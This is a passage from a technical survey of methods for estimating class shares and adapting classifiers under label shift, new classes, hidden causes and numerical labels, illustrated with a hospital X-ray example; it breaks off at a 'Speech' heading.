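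In reality the hospital doesn't know where the region is, or whether there is one. Suppose the smallest ratio q(S)/p(S) is 0.95 outside a region T that contains 1 in 10,000 known images. If the ratio inside T is also 0.95, then under irreducibility 5 percent of January patients have the new disease. If the ratio inside T is 0.5, half do. A sample of 10,000 January images contains an average of 0.95 images from T in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so no estimator can reliably tell the cases apart. A larger sample would help with this T, but the same problem would arise again with a smaller T.

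Blanchard and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, the worst-case average error of any estimator is at least a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sample sizes. They also constructed an estimator that converges to α for every fixed pair of distributions that satisfies irreducibility. So α has a pointwise consistent estimator but no uniformly consistent one, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

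Confidence limits for the new class's share exist on one side only. With n August images and m January images, a valid lower limit has the form

1 − min_S (q̂(S) + ε_m) / (p̂(S) − ε_n),

where q̂ and p̂ are the sample frequencies. S ranges over the regions that a chosen family of classifiers can pick out, and the margins ε are wider for richer families. If this limit is above zero, the hospital can be confident that something new has arrived. But Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit is valid for all distributions, so the hospital can never be equally confident that nothing has.

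A guaranteed rate requires a further assumption, such as the one Scott (2015) supplied in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* describes it as requiring balls of positive probability in the input space, which amounts to a pure region with some volume. The error then shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. But the constant factor depends on how much of the data falls in the region, so a single sample size works for all allowed distributions only if the analyst also assumes a minimum probability for the region.

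Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) presented what they believed to be the first efficient algorithm with a proven convergence rate. Like other kernel methods, however, it has trouble with large, high-dimensional datasets.

### Best Bin Estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use a classifier to search for a pure region. Their method, Best Bin Estimation (BBE), has four steps:

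1. Train a classifier to tell August images from January images, and set some images from each month aside. Many January images belong to the known class, so the classifier cannot be very accurate.
2. Score the held-out images, with high scores for those that look most like August. For each threshold t, let P̂(t) and Q̂(t) be the shares of August and January images that score at least t. The images above a threshold form a "top bin".
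3. Choose the threshold that minimizes the ratio plus a penalty for small bins: Q̂(t)/P̂(t) + ((1 + γ)/P̂(t)) (√(log(4/δ)/2m) + √(log(4/δ)/2n)). Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ is now a small positive constant.
4. Report Q̂(t)/P̂(t) at that threshold as the estimate of α.

Training against a mixture still gives the right ranking, because q(x)/p(x) = α + (1 − α) g(x)/p(x). The images with the lowest ratio of January to August probability are also the least likely to be new. BBE needs only this ranking, while importance weighting needs the ratio's value at every image and therefore requires calibrated scores.

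The penalty prevents the method from choosing a bin that looks pure only because it is nearly empty. In the following invented example, α is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and γ is negligible:

| Known images in the bin | New images in the bin | True ratio | Ratio plus penalty, 10,000 images from each month | Ratio plus penalty, 100,000 from each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.505 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
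| 0.1% | 0% | 0.50 | 27.7 | 9.1 |

With 10,000 images from each month, BBE would typically choose the largest bin and overestimate α by about five percentage points. With 100,000, it can use the smaller, purer bin in the second row.

Let P, Q and G be the true shares of known, January and new images above a threshold, and let t* be the threshold with the smallest Q(t)/P(t). Garg and colleagues prove that for large enough samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

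|α̂ − Q(t*)/P(t*)| ≤ (K/P(t*)) (√(log(4/δ)/m) + √(log(4/δ)/n)),

where K is a constant. The ratio Q(t*)/P(t*) itself exceeds α by (1 − α) G(t*)/P(t*), which is zero if the bin is pure. More data cannot remove this bias if the classifier never isolates a pure bin.

Since P(t*) is in the denominator, a bin half as large needs four times as much data for the same bound. For a bin that contains 1 in 10,000 known images, with K = 1 and δ = 0.1, a bound of 0.01 would require about 15 trillion images from each month. That is far more than the 170 million in the earlier calculation, because the bound does not account for the lower variation in counts of rare images.

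Even if the data contain a pure region, the trained classifier must therefore also rank a reasonable number of images from it above all the new ones. Garg and colleagues show that a perfect ranking would meet this requirement, but they leave open when ordinary training will. They rely on the observation that networks often produce a nearly pure top bin.

### Training without memorizing the mixture

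A large network that memorizes which images came from January gives low scores even to January images of the known class, so both the ranking and the estimate get worse as training continues. Garg and colleagues counter this with an objective called Conditional Value Ignoring Risk (CVIR). Given α, each pass through the data works as follows:

1. Rank the January training images by how much they look like the known class.
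2. Set aside the top fraction α of them.
3. Train the network to separate the August images from the remaining January images, which it treats as new.

If α is 0.9, the network trains on only the 10% of January's images that look least like August's. Early in training, networks tend to score known images higher than new ones, so most of the discarded images would have taught the network the wrong answer.

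CVIR needs α and BBE needs a good classifier, so the full procedure, (TED)ⁿ (for "Transform-Estimate-Discard"), alternates between them. It begins with 100 ordinary passes as a warm start, because early estimates of α are often close to 1 and using them would discard nearly everything. Before each later pass, it re-estimates α with BBE and discards that fraction. It omits CVIR's weights on the two parts of the loss, partly because Byrd and Lipton had found that such weights have little effect on deep networks.

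Garg and colleagues tested the methods on standard datasets by hiding the labels of one class. The true α was 0.5, and the table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Task and network | (TED)ⁿ | BBE alone | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five (ResNet) | 2.6 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
| Dogs against cats (ResNet) | 7.8 | 17.6 | 33.1 |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 (small network) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
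| Positive against negative film reviews (BERT) | 0.8 | 1.1 | not tested |

The figures for BBE alone are optimistic, because the experimenters used true labels to decide when to stop training. They did not do this for (TED)ⁿ. It also classified 82.7 percent of test images correctly on the first task, compared with 77.2 percent for the leading earlier method, which was given the true α.

The results depend heavily on the network. When a simple fully connected network replaced the ResNet on the first task, the error of (TED)ⁿ rose to 22.5 points, compared with 17.7 for BBE alone and 13.8 for a competing method.

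BBE remains in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate prevalence.

### Many known classes and one new one

The hospital's archive contains several conditions, and their proportions may change when the new disease arrives. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study this combination in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. In *open set label shift*, each of k known classes keeps its class-conditional distribution, the proportions of these classes can change freely, and the target may contain one additional class. With no new class this is ordinary label shift, and with k = 1 it is the mixture problem above.

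They prove that either of two conditions identifies all the shares. One is that every known class has a pure region of its own. The other is that the new class does not overlap with any known class, and the known class-conditional distributions are linearly independent. At a minimum, the known distributions must be linearly independent somewhere outside the new class's range. This weaker condition is not sufficient, because two different regions can both satisfy it and give different answers.

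*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) reduced estimating class shares to mixture proportion estimation. If every known class has its own pure region, one can estimate each share separately, treating all other classes as "new", and subtract the total from 1. But impure bins push each estimate upward, and the errors add up. If a method overestimates each of 80 known classes by a quarter of a percentage point, it underestimates the new class by 20 points.

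Garg and colleagues avoid most of this with a procedure called PULSE:

1. Train a classifier on the k known classes and use a version of BBE to estimate each one's share of the target.
2. Rescale these estimates to add up to 1, and use them only as relative shares within the known part of the target.
3. Resample the source so that its classes have these relative shares.
4. Treat the resampled source as a single known class, and estimate the new class's share with BBE and CVIR.
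5. For each image, multiply the estimated probability that it is not new by the label-shift-corrected probability of each known class.

On CIFAR-10, PULSE classified 86.1 percent of target images correctly, and its estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 percentage points. The approach with k separate estimates classified 83.6 percent correctly and was off by 3.6 points. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, which has many more classes. There, PULSE classified 63.4 percent correctly and was off by 7.8 points, while the approach with separate estimates classified 36.3 percent correctly and was off by 29.8 points. The separate classifiers label an image as new whenever all of them reject it, so they recognized 99 percent of the new images but only 23 percent of the known ones. A simpler baseline that trained a classifier to separate source from target estimated the new class's share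 better than PULSE on CIFAR-100, with an error of 4.6 points, but was much less accurate overall. On photographs of skin diseases, PULSE classified 48.9 percent of images correctly, and its estimate of the share was off by 4.3 points.

If every known class has a pure top bin, the total error in the estimated shares is at most of order

√(k³ log(4k/δ)/n) + √(k² log(4k/δ)/m).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping the same bound when going from 10 classes to 100 requires 1,000 times as many source images and 100 times as many target images. The class-conditional distributions stayed fixed by construction, as in most early label shift experiments.

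### A missing combination

Sometimes the source contains every class but lacks one combination of class and circumstance. Suppose the hospital's archive has adults with and without pneumonia, but only healthy children. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this situation. It assumes that images within each combination look the same in source and target, and that the circumstance (here, age group) is known for every target image.

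The problem then splits in two. Among adults it is ordinary label shift, and maximum likelihood can estimate the shares from a classifier's probabilities. Among children, January's images are a mixture of a known group, the healthy, and an unseen one, the sick. If α is the healthy share of January's children, Bayes' rule gives a child with image x a probability of

1 − α p(x)/q(x)

of being sick, where p describes healthy children and q all of January's children. A classifier that separates the two samples can estimate the ratio.

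Ying and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 11,788 bird photographs, where the missing combination was waterbirds on a water background. The method predicted more accurately than baselines that ignored the missing group. But their convergence theorem covers only the shares in the complete group, which corresponds to the adults. For the children, they require a pure region. Their simulation, which uses normal distributions with equal variances, satisfies irreducibility but has no pure region.

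### Using stand-ins for the new class

Maximum likelihood can also handle a new class if the analyst supplies stand-ins for it, such as images generated with random noise. One classifier estimates h(x), the probability that an image is from a known class rather than a stand-in. Another estimates f_j(x), the probability of each known class j. The products h(x)f_j(x), together with 1 − h(x) for the new class, give probabilities for all k + 1 classes, and the analyst can run ordinary maximum likelihood label shift estimation on them.

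This requires no pure region, but it assumes that real images of the new class have the same distribution as the stand-ins. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of the stand-ins and 5 percent of known images, but only 50 percent of real images of the new disease. If 20 percent of January patients have the disease, the detector flags 14 percent of the January images. Solving the mixture equation with the stand-ins' rate gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6 percent, about half the true share. If the real images were easier to detect than the stand-ins, the estimate would be too high.

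## Hidden classes and hidden causes

In the problems so far, the hospital had labels for at least one class. Suppose instead that it joins a network of hospitals that share X-rays but no diagnoses, and that the mix of diseases varies by hospital. If each disease looks the same at every hospital, the differences between hospitals carry information about the diseases, even without labels.

Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022) study this situation in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*. The data come from r domains (here, hospitals) and k classes. Each class has the same class-conditional distribution p(x|y) in every domain, but the class shares vary. The researchers aim to recover the shares and a classifier for each domain. Because the data are unlabeled, they can recover the classes only up to relabeling. Their guiding idea is that inputs whose frequencies rise and fall together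 across domains belong to the same class. For example, a caterpillar looks nothing like a butterfly, but places with many butterflies of one species also have many of its caterpillars.

### Factorizing a table of hospitals

Suppose first that there are only m different kinds of image. Let M be the table of how common each kind is in each domain, which the data reveal. Label shift then implies

M = B S,

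where B holds the probability of each kind of image given each class, and S holds the share of each class in each domain. Both B and S are unknown. Topic models, which sort documents by subject, solve the same equation with words in place of images, documents in place of domains and topics in place of classes.

Here is an invented example with two hospitals and two diseases:

| Kind of image | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
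|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 15% |
| b | 50% | 50% |
| c | 10% | 35% |

One explanation is that everyone at hospital 1 has one disease and everyone at hospital 2 has the other. Many other explanations fit equally well, so S is not identified. Topic models avoid this problem with "anchor words", which occur in only one topic. Anchor words correspond to the pure regions in the mixture problem, but here every class needs one. In the table, only a and c can be the pure kinds. The disease that produces a must then be 40/15 times as common at hospital 1 as at hospital 2, and the disease that produces c must be 10/35 times as common. Both conditions hold only if the first disease has a share of 80 percent at hospital 1 and 30 percent at hospital 2.

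In general, the factorization is unique up to relabeling if every class has a pure kind of image, there are at least as many domains as classes, and S has rank k. The analyst also has to know k. Rank k is again a yes-or-no condition, but the estimates become more sensitive to error as S gets closer to having a lower rank. In the example, an error of 1 percent in the ratio for kind c moves the estimate for hospital 2 from 30 to 29.9 percent. If the true shares were 52 and 48 percent, the same error would move it from 48 to 44.8 percent.

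### Predicting the domain

Real X-rays do not come in a short list of kinds, so Roberts and colleagues train a network to predict which domain an image came from. This needs no class labels. With equal numbers of images from each domain, the ideal output is

q(d|x) = Σ_y q(d|y) q(y|x),

where q here describes the pooled data. In a pure region of class y, q(y|x) is 1, so every image there gets the same output, q(d|y). In the example, any image of kind a has a 73 percent chance of coming from hospital 1. Roberts and colleagues prove that no image outside the region gets this output. The network therefore reduces each image to r numbers and shrinks each pure region to a single point. If every pure region has at least some fixed probability, this is enough to identify the shares and the classifiers.

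Their estimator, DDFA (for "Discriminate-Discretize-Factorize-Adjust"), follows the proof:

1. Train the network to predict the domain.
2. Run all images through it and group similar outputs into at least k clusters.
3. Count how many of each domain's images fall in each cluster, and factorize the resulting table into two matrices without negative entries.
4. Use the estimated shares to turn the network's output for an image into class probabilities, and adjust them to the image's own domain with Bayes' rule.

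The proof assumes the exact q(d|x). A trained network only approximates it, so each point spreads into a cloud, and the clustering step may fail to separate the pure clouds from the rest. Roberts and colleagues give no convergence guarantee or finite-sample bound for DDFA. They also avoided factorization algorithms that enforce the anchor condition exactly, because these were too sensitive to noise.

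They tested DDFA on photographs, with domains that they created by sampling the classes in different proportions. The comparison method, SCAN, groups images by visual similarity and ignores the domains. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-20, which has 20 classes, with 30 domains and the best possible matching of clusters to classes:

| Variation in class shares | SCAN | DDFA from scratch | DDFA starting from SCAN's weights |
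|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45% | 49% | 87% |
| Medium | 44% | 29% | 69% |
| Small | 44% | 12% | 52% |

The domains help a lot, but mostly when the network already has good visual features and each class is concentrated in a few domains. In the bottom row, where the average share is only 5 percent, even the best version's estimated shares were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. On photographs of two species of butterflies and moths, including their caterpillars, SCAN was right 59 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. DDFA reached 95 percent with two very different domains, but only 61 percent with ten similar ones.

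The images are natural, but the experimenters constructed the domains so that label shift held. They also capped the condition number of S, at values between 3 and 20, which excluded domains too similar for a stable answer. A real network of hospitals could include such domains.

### A cause that nobody recorded

Now suppose the source has labels again, but some patients have a chronic lung condition, U = 1, that nobody recorded. Among patients with cloudy X-rays, 20 percent of those with the condition and 80 percent of those without it have pneumonia. The condition affects 10 percent of source patients and 50 percent of target patients, and cloudy X-rays are equally common with and without it. A patient with a cloudy X-ray therefore has a 74 percent chance of pneumonia in the source and a 50 percent chance in the target, so the covariate shift assumption fails. The label shift assumption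 generally fails too, because the share of patients with the condition also changes within the groups with and without pneumonia.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, assume that only the distribution of U changes and that everything else stays fixed given U. This implies

q(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x) q(u)/p(u).

If the source data included U, the hospital could estimate q(u)/p(u) by treating U as the label in a label shift method. Without U, it needs two other variables in the source data. A *proxy* W is a noisy indicator of U, such as the area where a patient lives if U is income. A *concept* C accounts for all the dependence between image and label within each group defined by U. It might be a physician's summary of the image.

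If U takes only a few values, the proof works with probability tables. An eigendecomposition of two source tables gives p(w|u), up to relabeling of U. Inverting p(w|u) gives p(u|x), inverting p(u|x) gives q(u)/p(u), and one more inversion gives p(y|x, u). The proof is also an algorithm, but each inversion can amplify errors from the previous step.

It also requires estimates of probabilities or densities, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider impractical as the dimension grows. For such data they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, and build the assumed causal structure into it. They tested it only on simulated data with a handful of variables. The share of U = 1 rose from 10 percent in the source to 90 percent in the target, and the proxy was very noisy. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above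 a random negative one:

| Model | AUROC in the target |
|---|---|
| Trained on the source, no adaptation | 0.69 |
| Importance weights for covariate shift | 0.33 |
| BBSE, the confusion-matrix method | 0.68 |
| Autoencoder without the causal structure | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder with the causal structure | 0.81 |
| Adjustment with U known | 0.92 |

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift was useless or harmful, while using the right causal structure closed about half the gap to the model with access to U. The eigendecomposition method for continuous data did worse than no adaptation when the proxy was this noisy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say the autoencoder is hard to tune, and they prove no error bounds for it.

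### The bridge equation

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering U at all, so U may even be continuous. In return, their method needs W and C in the target as well as the source. It looks for a *bridge function* h that satisfies

E_p[Y | c, x] = ∫ h(w, c) p(w | c, x) dw

for all c and x in the source. The left side is an ordinary prediction of the label. On the right, h predicts the label from the proxy and the concept, and only has to be correct on average over the proxy values that occur with c and x. The target prediction is then

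E_q[Y | x] = ∫∫ h(w, c) q(w, c | x) dw dc.

This works if h is correct on average within each group of U, because h then stays correct on average when the group sizes change. The source equation implies only that the errors within groups cancel when averaged over the groups that occur with each c and x. *Completeness* rules out such cancellation by assuming that the only function of U that averages to zero for every combination of x and c is zero itself. This means that any difference in the hidden cause leaves some trace in the observed data. U must also satisfy overlap.

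Completeness does not limit how faint the trace may be. Leave out the concept, and suppose that the proxy takes two values and that there are two kinds of image. The bridge equation becomes

m = K h,

where m holds the share of sick patients for each kind of image and K holds the probability of each proxy value. In both columns of this invented example, the correct solution is h = (0.6, 0.4):

| | Strong trace | Faint trace |
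|---|---|---|
| Share with W = 1, by kind of image | 90% and 10% | 50.5% and 49.5% |
| Smallest singular value of K | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| True shares of sick patients | 58% and 42% | 50.1% and 49.9% |
| Measured shares, each off by one point | 59% and 41% | 51.1% and 48.9% |
| Estimated h | (0.61, 0.39) | (1.6, −0.6) |
| Prediction for target images with W = 1 in 90% of cases (truth: 58%) | 59% | 138% |

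Completeness requires only that no singular value is exactly zero, so it holds in both columns. But a small singular value amplifies errors here, as it does in a confusion matrix. With continuous variables, K becomes an operator that typically has infinitely many singular values, which tend to zero. Small singular values are then the normal case, and the problem is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense.

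Tsai and colleagues handle this with penalties that keep the estimated functions small. Their estimator uses a kernel method to predict features of the proxy from x and c, then regresses the label on the predicted features and c. They tested it on dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images of computer-drawn shapes, where the hidden cause was the shape's rotation. The estimator's error stayed close to that of a model trained on target labels, even when the target consisted mostly of rotations that were rare in the source.

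They also ran a small test on real chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, which an existing network had reduced to short feature vectors. The task was to predict whether a radiologist had found anything wrong. They resampled patients to change how strongly the label depended on sex. Age served as the proxy and the written radiology report as the concept. The method recovered much of the performance of a model trained on target labels. However, the labels came from the radiology reports, so the target data included text that nearly gave the answer, and a hospital with such reports would have little need for the method.

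Tsai and colleagues' second version replaces the concept with labeled data from several source domains. If U has finitely many values, this version needs at least as many domains as values, and the domains must meet conditions on how they differ. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general. In their example, U is an angle, and in domain number r its density for a given image is (1 + cos(rU))/2π. With k source domains, an error of cos((k + 1)U) averages to zero in every one of them, so it can't be detected from the source data, but it averages to 0.5 in domain k + 1. On the chest X-rays, with two source domains, this version did no better than kernel methods that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few domains, or too little difference between them, for such noisy data.

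### Valid at one distribution, unreliable next to it

Other work on such equations is more optimistic. Often the analyst needs only an average that depends on h, such as a mean outcome, and some estimators of such averages are much more accurate than the estimate of h itself. These methods also estimate a function g that solves a companion equation, and they combine h and g so that errors in the two functions affect the result only through their product. If both estimates improve fast enough, this product becomes negligible. This allows *root-n inference*, meaning that the error in the estimated average shrinks like 1/√n and the usual 95 percent confidence interval is valid in large samples.

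Graham and Rotnitzky (2026), in *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, prove that this guarantee can hold at one distribution and fail at others nearby. When the variables are continuous and mild regularity conditions hold, the average can be arbitrarily large at distributions arbitrarily close to the true one in Hellinger distance. So no estimator is uniformly consistent over any neighborhood of the true distribution, however small, and any confidence interval that is valid throughout such a neighborhood has infinite expected length, whatever the sample size.

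Their numerical example has only three values per variable. One row of a table of conditional probabilities is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the average of interest is 4.3. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the first entry to the second, except for one billionth, which goes to the third, raises the average to about 64. Such a jump is typical for continuous variables, but for variables with few values it requires an unusual starting table, in which both equations have several solutions.

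Stronger assumptions help, but continuity is easier to restore than ordinary root-n inference. The table describes distributions at which both equations are ill-posed and, like the theorems, leaves aside some regularity conditions:

| Assumption about h (or, alternatively, g) | Does the average change continuously? | Do ordinary confidence intervals hold up nearby? |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | No | No |
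| The smallest solution has a fixed upper limit on its size | Yes | Not if there are several solutions |
| The same limit, and the solution is unique at the true distribution | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed limit on a stricter measure of size (a *source condition*) | Yes | Yes, even with several solutions |

The reason is that the size of h in each direction is a measured effect divided by a singular value σ. An upper limit on h keeps this ratio bounded, but the ratio can still change abruptly when σ rises from zero to a tiny positive value. A source condition limits the ratio to a constant times a positive power of σ, so the directions with the smallest σ contribute almost nothing. Graham and Rotnitzky simulated a case with multiple bounded solutions. Nominal 95 percent intervals had 65 percent coverage with 200 observations and 55 percent with 200,000.

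It is hard to say when an analyst may assume these limits. In one of Graham and Rotnitzky's examples, some people in a survey do not report an outcome, but a related variable is known for everyone. If the related variable has the same distribution given the outcome among respondents and nonrespondents, this is label shift, with respondents as the source population. The companion function is then essentially the importance weight of the outcome, and a strong enough form of overlap limits its size. Graham and Rotnitzky know of no comparable argument for proxies of a hidden cause. There, h may need large positive and negative values that cancel, even if the outcome is bounded. They also know of no structural reason for the source condition to hold in any of their examples.

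Their theorems concern averages in causal inference and missing data, so they do not directly cover the predictor of Tsai and colleagues. But the average predicted label in the target also depends on a bridge function that solves this kind of equation, so it is probably not much more stable than those averages.

### Proxies that cannot tell causes apart

Completeness fails outright if two values of the hidden cause produce the same distribution of proxy values. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an expert who grades drone manufacturers on quality but cannot distinguish some of them. They group all hidden values that look the same through the proxy into one *latent equivalent class*. The proxy's distribution in each domain is then a mixture over these classes:

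P(W | x, z) = Σ_j π_j(x, z) P_j(W),

where z is the domain and π_j(x, z) is the probability of class j given the image and the domain.

They replace completeness with a requirement that the source domains mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. For almost every x, the matrix of the weights π_j(x, z), with one row per domain and one column per class, must have rank equal to the number of classes. This is weaker than completeness because differences within a class no longer have to show up in the proxy. Those differences must then not affect the prediction, which is another of their assumptions. Suppose smokers and former miners produce the same proxy values but have different rates of pneumonia. If the target has more former miners and fewer smokers, the proxy values will not reflect the change.

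Since expert judgments are expensive, their method chooses which examples to send to the expert, favoring those that help separate the classes. It also uses a small labeled sample from the target. Rahiminasab and colleagues report a lower mean squared error than earlier methods on synthetic data and on three semi-synthetic datasets. One is dSprites again, and the other two are tabular datasets, IHDP from a study of infant health and ACS Folktables from a US census survey. None of these contains natural images. Like completeness, the rank condition can be close to failing even when it holds.

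### Learning the hidden variables from images

Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) use no proxies in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They assume that a smooth, invertible function turns a few hidden variables into the image, and that the hidden variables and the label form a causal graph. Any mechanism in the graph may change between domains. The data are labeled images from several source domains and unlabeled images from the target.

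The label's *Markov blanket* is the set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting the label. It consists of the label's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Ng and colleagues prove that data from enough domains identify the blanket as a whole, but they show that this is often not enough for adaptation. If only the causes change, the hospital can keep its old classifier. If the label's own frequency changes, the hospital has to correct for label shift, which requires knowing which parts of the blanket are effects. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the blanket into its three parts and prove that the joint distribution of images and labels in the target is then identified.

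Of the methods for hidden causes described here, this one is the most clearly aimed at natural images, and Ng and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods on real-world datasets. However, the theorem about the blanket requires the source distributions to differ in enough independent ways, which takes at least 2n + e + 1 domains for n hidden variables with e direct links among them. Their illustration uses pictures of horses from PACS, a standard benchmark, and has four hidden variables. It would therefore need at least nine domains, but PACS has only four (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches).

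## Labels that are not a short list: numbers, speech and free text

The confusion-matrix method for label shift needs one row and one column for each class. For pneumonia, that is a table of four numbers, which the hospital can fill in from its August archive. But a label can also be a number (such as a blood test result), a spoken sentence or a page of text.

### When the label is a number

Suppose the hospital wants to know how the level y of some marker of inflammation is distributed among January's patients. Under label shift, patients with the same level produce the same distribution of images in both months, so

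q(x) = ∫ p(x|y) q(y) dy.

This is the equation b = Aπ with an integral in place of the sum. The unknown is now a function, and a classifier with finitely many outputs gives only finitely many equations for it. A yes-or-no classifier gives too few equations even for three labels. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) gives an example where any share of the second label from 0 to 15 percent fits the data.

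An output that is itself a number can be enough. Suppose a network reduces each image to a reading x = y + e, where e is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution of x is then a blurred version of the distribution of y. Statisticians call the task of undoing the blur *deconvolution*. To see what it involves, think of the density of y as a sum of waves. The noise multiplies a wave that varies like cos(ty) by

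exp(−t²/2).

This factor is never zero, so no wave vanishes and q(y) is identified. But at t = 5 the factor is exp(−12.5), or about 1/270,000. Recovering that wave means multiplying by about 270,000, which multiplies the sampling error by the same amount.

For example, suppose y is spread over a wide range and its density varies like 1 + cos(5y), with a peak every 1.26 units and almost no patients midway between peaks. The density of x then varies by less than four parts in a million. The hospital would need about 140 billion patients before this variation was as large as its standard error.

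Collecting more data reduces the error very slowly. With n patients, the sampling error in the strength of each wave is about 1/√n, so the highest usable frequency is about √(log n), which is 2.6 for a thousand patients, 3.7 for a million and 5.3 for a trillion. If the analyst assumes only a limit on the second derivative of q(y), the best possible worst-case error is known to shrink like 1/log n. Each halving of the error then requires squaring the sample size, first from a thousand to a million, then from a million to a trillion.

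Sorting y into ranges restores a confusion matrix but not stability. If the ranges are one unit wide and every second one holds too many patients, the noise shrinks this alternating pattern by a factor of more than 100. With ranges half a unit wide, the factor is in the hundreds of millions.

The mean of y, by contrast, is easy to estimate, because the noise averages to zero and the mean of y therefore equals the mean of x. If y has a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 patients give a standard error of 0.014, compared with 0.010 if the hospital measured y directly. The variance of y is also easy to estimate, since it is the variance of x minus 1. If the hospital knew that y was normally distributed, the mean and variance would determine the whole distribution.

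In general, the target average of a function s(y) is easy to estimate if some function b(x) with a moderate variance satisfies

E[b(x) | y] = s(y) for every y,

because the hospital can then average b(x) over January's images. For the mean, b(x) is just x. For the wave cos(5y), b(x) is exp(12.5) cos(5x), which is correct and useless. For the share of patients above a cutoff, no such b exists, because averaging over normal noise always gives a smooth function of y, and s(y) jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. The mean and the share above the cutoff are both identified, from the same data and the same assumption, but only the mean has an estimator with the usual 1/√n error.

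### Estimators for numerical labels

Research on this case is scarce compared with the work on classes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReTaSA*, estimate the importance weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) from the equation

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ p(y|x) w(y) dy.

The solution is unique under completeness, the condition that also appeared for hidden causes, but a small error on the left can change it greatly. They therefore write ρ(y) = w(y) − 1 and η(x) = q(x)/p(x) − 1, and choose the ρ that minimizes

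‖Tρ − η‖² + α‖ρ‖²,

where Tρ is the average of ρ(y) given x, and α controls how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards "no shift". This only requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each source example. Kim and colleagues prove consistency under a source condition, like the one for bridge functions. Their method uses kernel density estimates and needs a heavier penalty as the number of inputs grows. For high-dimensional data, they first reduce x to a network's prediction of y, much as BBSE reduces an image to a predicted class.

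In a test on records of 1,035 baseball players, the method predicted height from body weight, with outfielders as the target group. It reduced the squared prediction error by 6.7 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for importance weights computed from the true heights. According to *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), wrong importance weights in this kind of regression cause a bias that more data do not remove.

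The 2023 method of Lee, Ma and Zhao avoids estimating w(y). It looks for a function b with E[b(x) | y] = y, and estimates the target mean as

(average of b(x) in the target) + (average of ρ*(y)(y − b(x)) in the source),

where ρ* is now any guess at the weights. The second term has mean zero whatever the guess, because y − b(x) averages to zero at each value of y. A bad guess therefore costs precision but causes no bias. The method also tolerates a wrong model of p(y|x). Finding b still requires solving an ill-posed integral equation, which they do with an iterative numerical method.

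The simulation has three inputs that are normally distributed given y, so it is a version of the deconvolution example. When the total sample doubled from 500 to 1,000, the standard error of the estimated mean fell by 30 percent, as expected at the usual rate. The standard error of the estimated median, which depends on the share of y below a cutoff, fell by only 21 percent.

They also estimated the average organ-failure score of 4,996 intensive care patients on Medicaid or Medicare, using labeled data from 11,695 patients with other insurance. The true mean was 3.74. Two versions of the method gave 3.75 and 3.76, while weighting by the guess alone gave 4.05.

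Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) do estimate w(y) in a follow-up, *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They approximate the density of y at a point by the average of a narrow bump around that point, then apply the earlier method to that average. In their simulation, using the estimated weights instead of a guess reduced the mean squared error of the estimated mean from 0.018 to 0.014, close to the 0.013 they got with the true weights.

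Their convergence rates depend on a lemma that puts a fixed limit on how much solving the integral equation can amplify an error. No such limit exists for a continuous label, because they also assume a square-integrable kernel, which makes the equation's singular values shrink to zero. The 2023 proofs have a similar gap. The argument works for labels with finitely many values, and estimates of the mean may still be fine for continuous labels if a well-behaved b exists.

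The main tests with numerical labels used few inputs:

| Method | Label | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReTaSA (2024) | Simulated | 1 |
| | Height of baseball players | 1 (weight) |
| | Temperature in a Hungarian city | 1 (humidity) |
| Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023) | Simulated | 3 |
| | Organ-failure score | 16, which one version compressed to 3 |
| Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) | Simulated | 3 |
| | Temperature in the same city | 1 (humidity) |

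The 2025 paper also counts plankton among 329,832 unlabeled photographs. However, the label there is yes or no, and the method uses a trained network's output probabilities instead of the pixels.

### Speech

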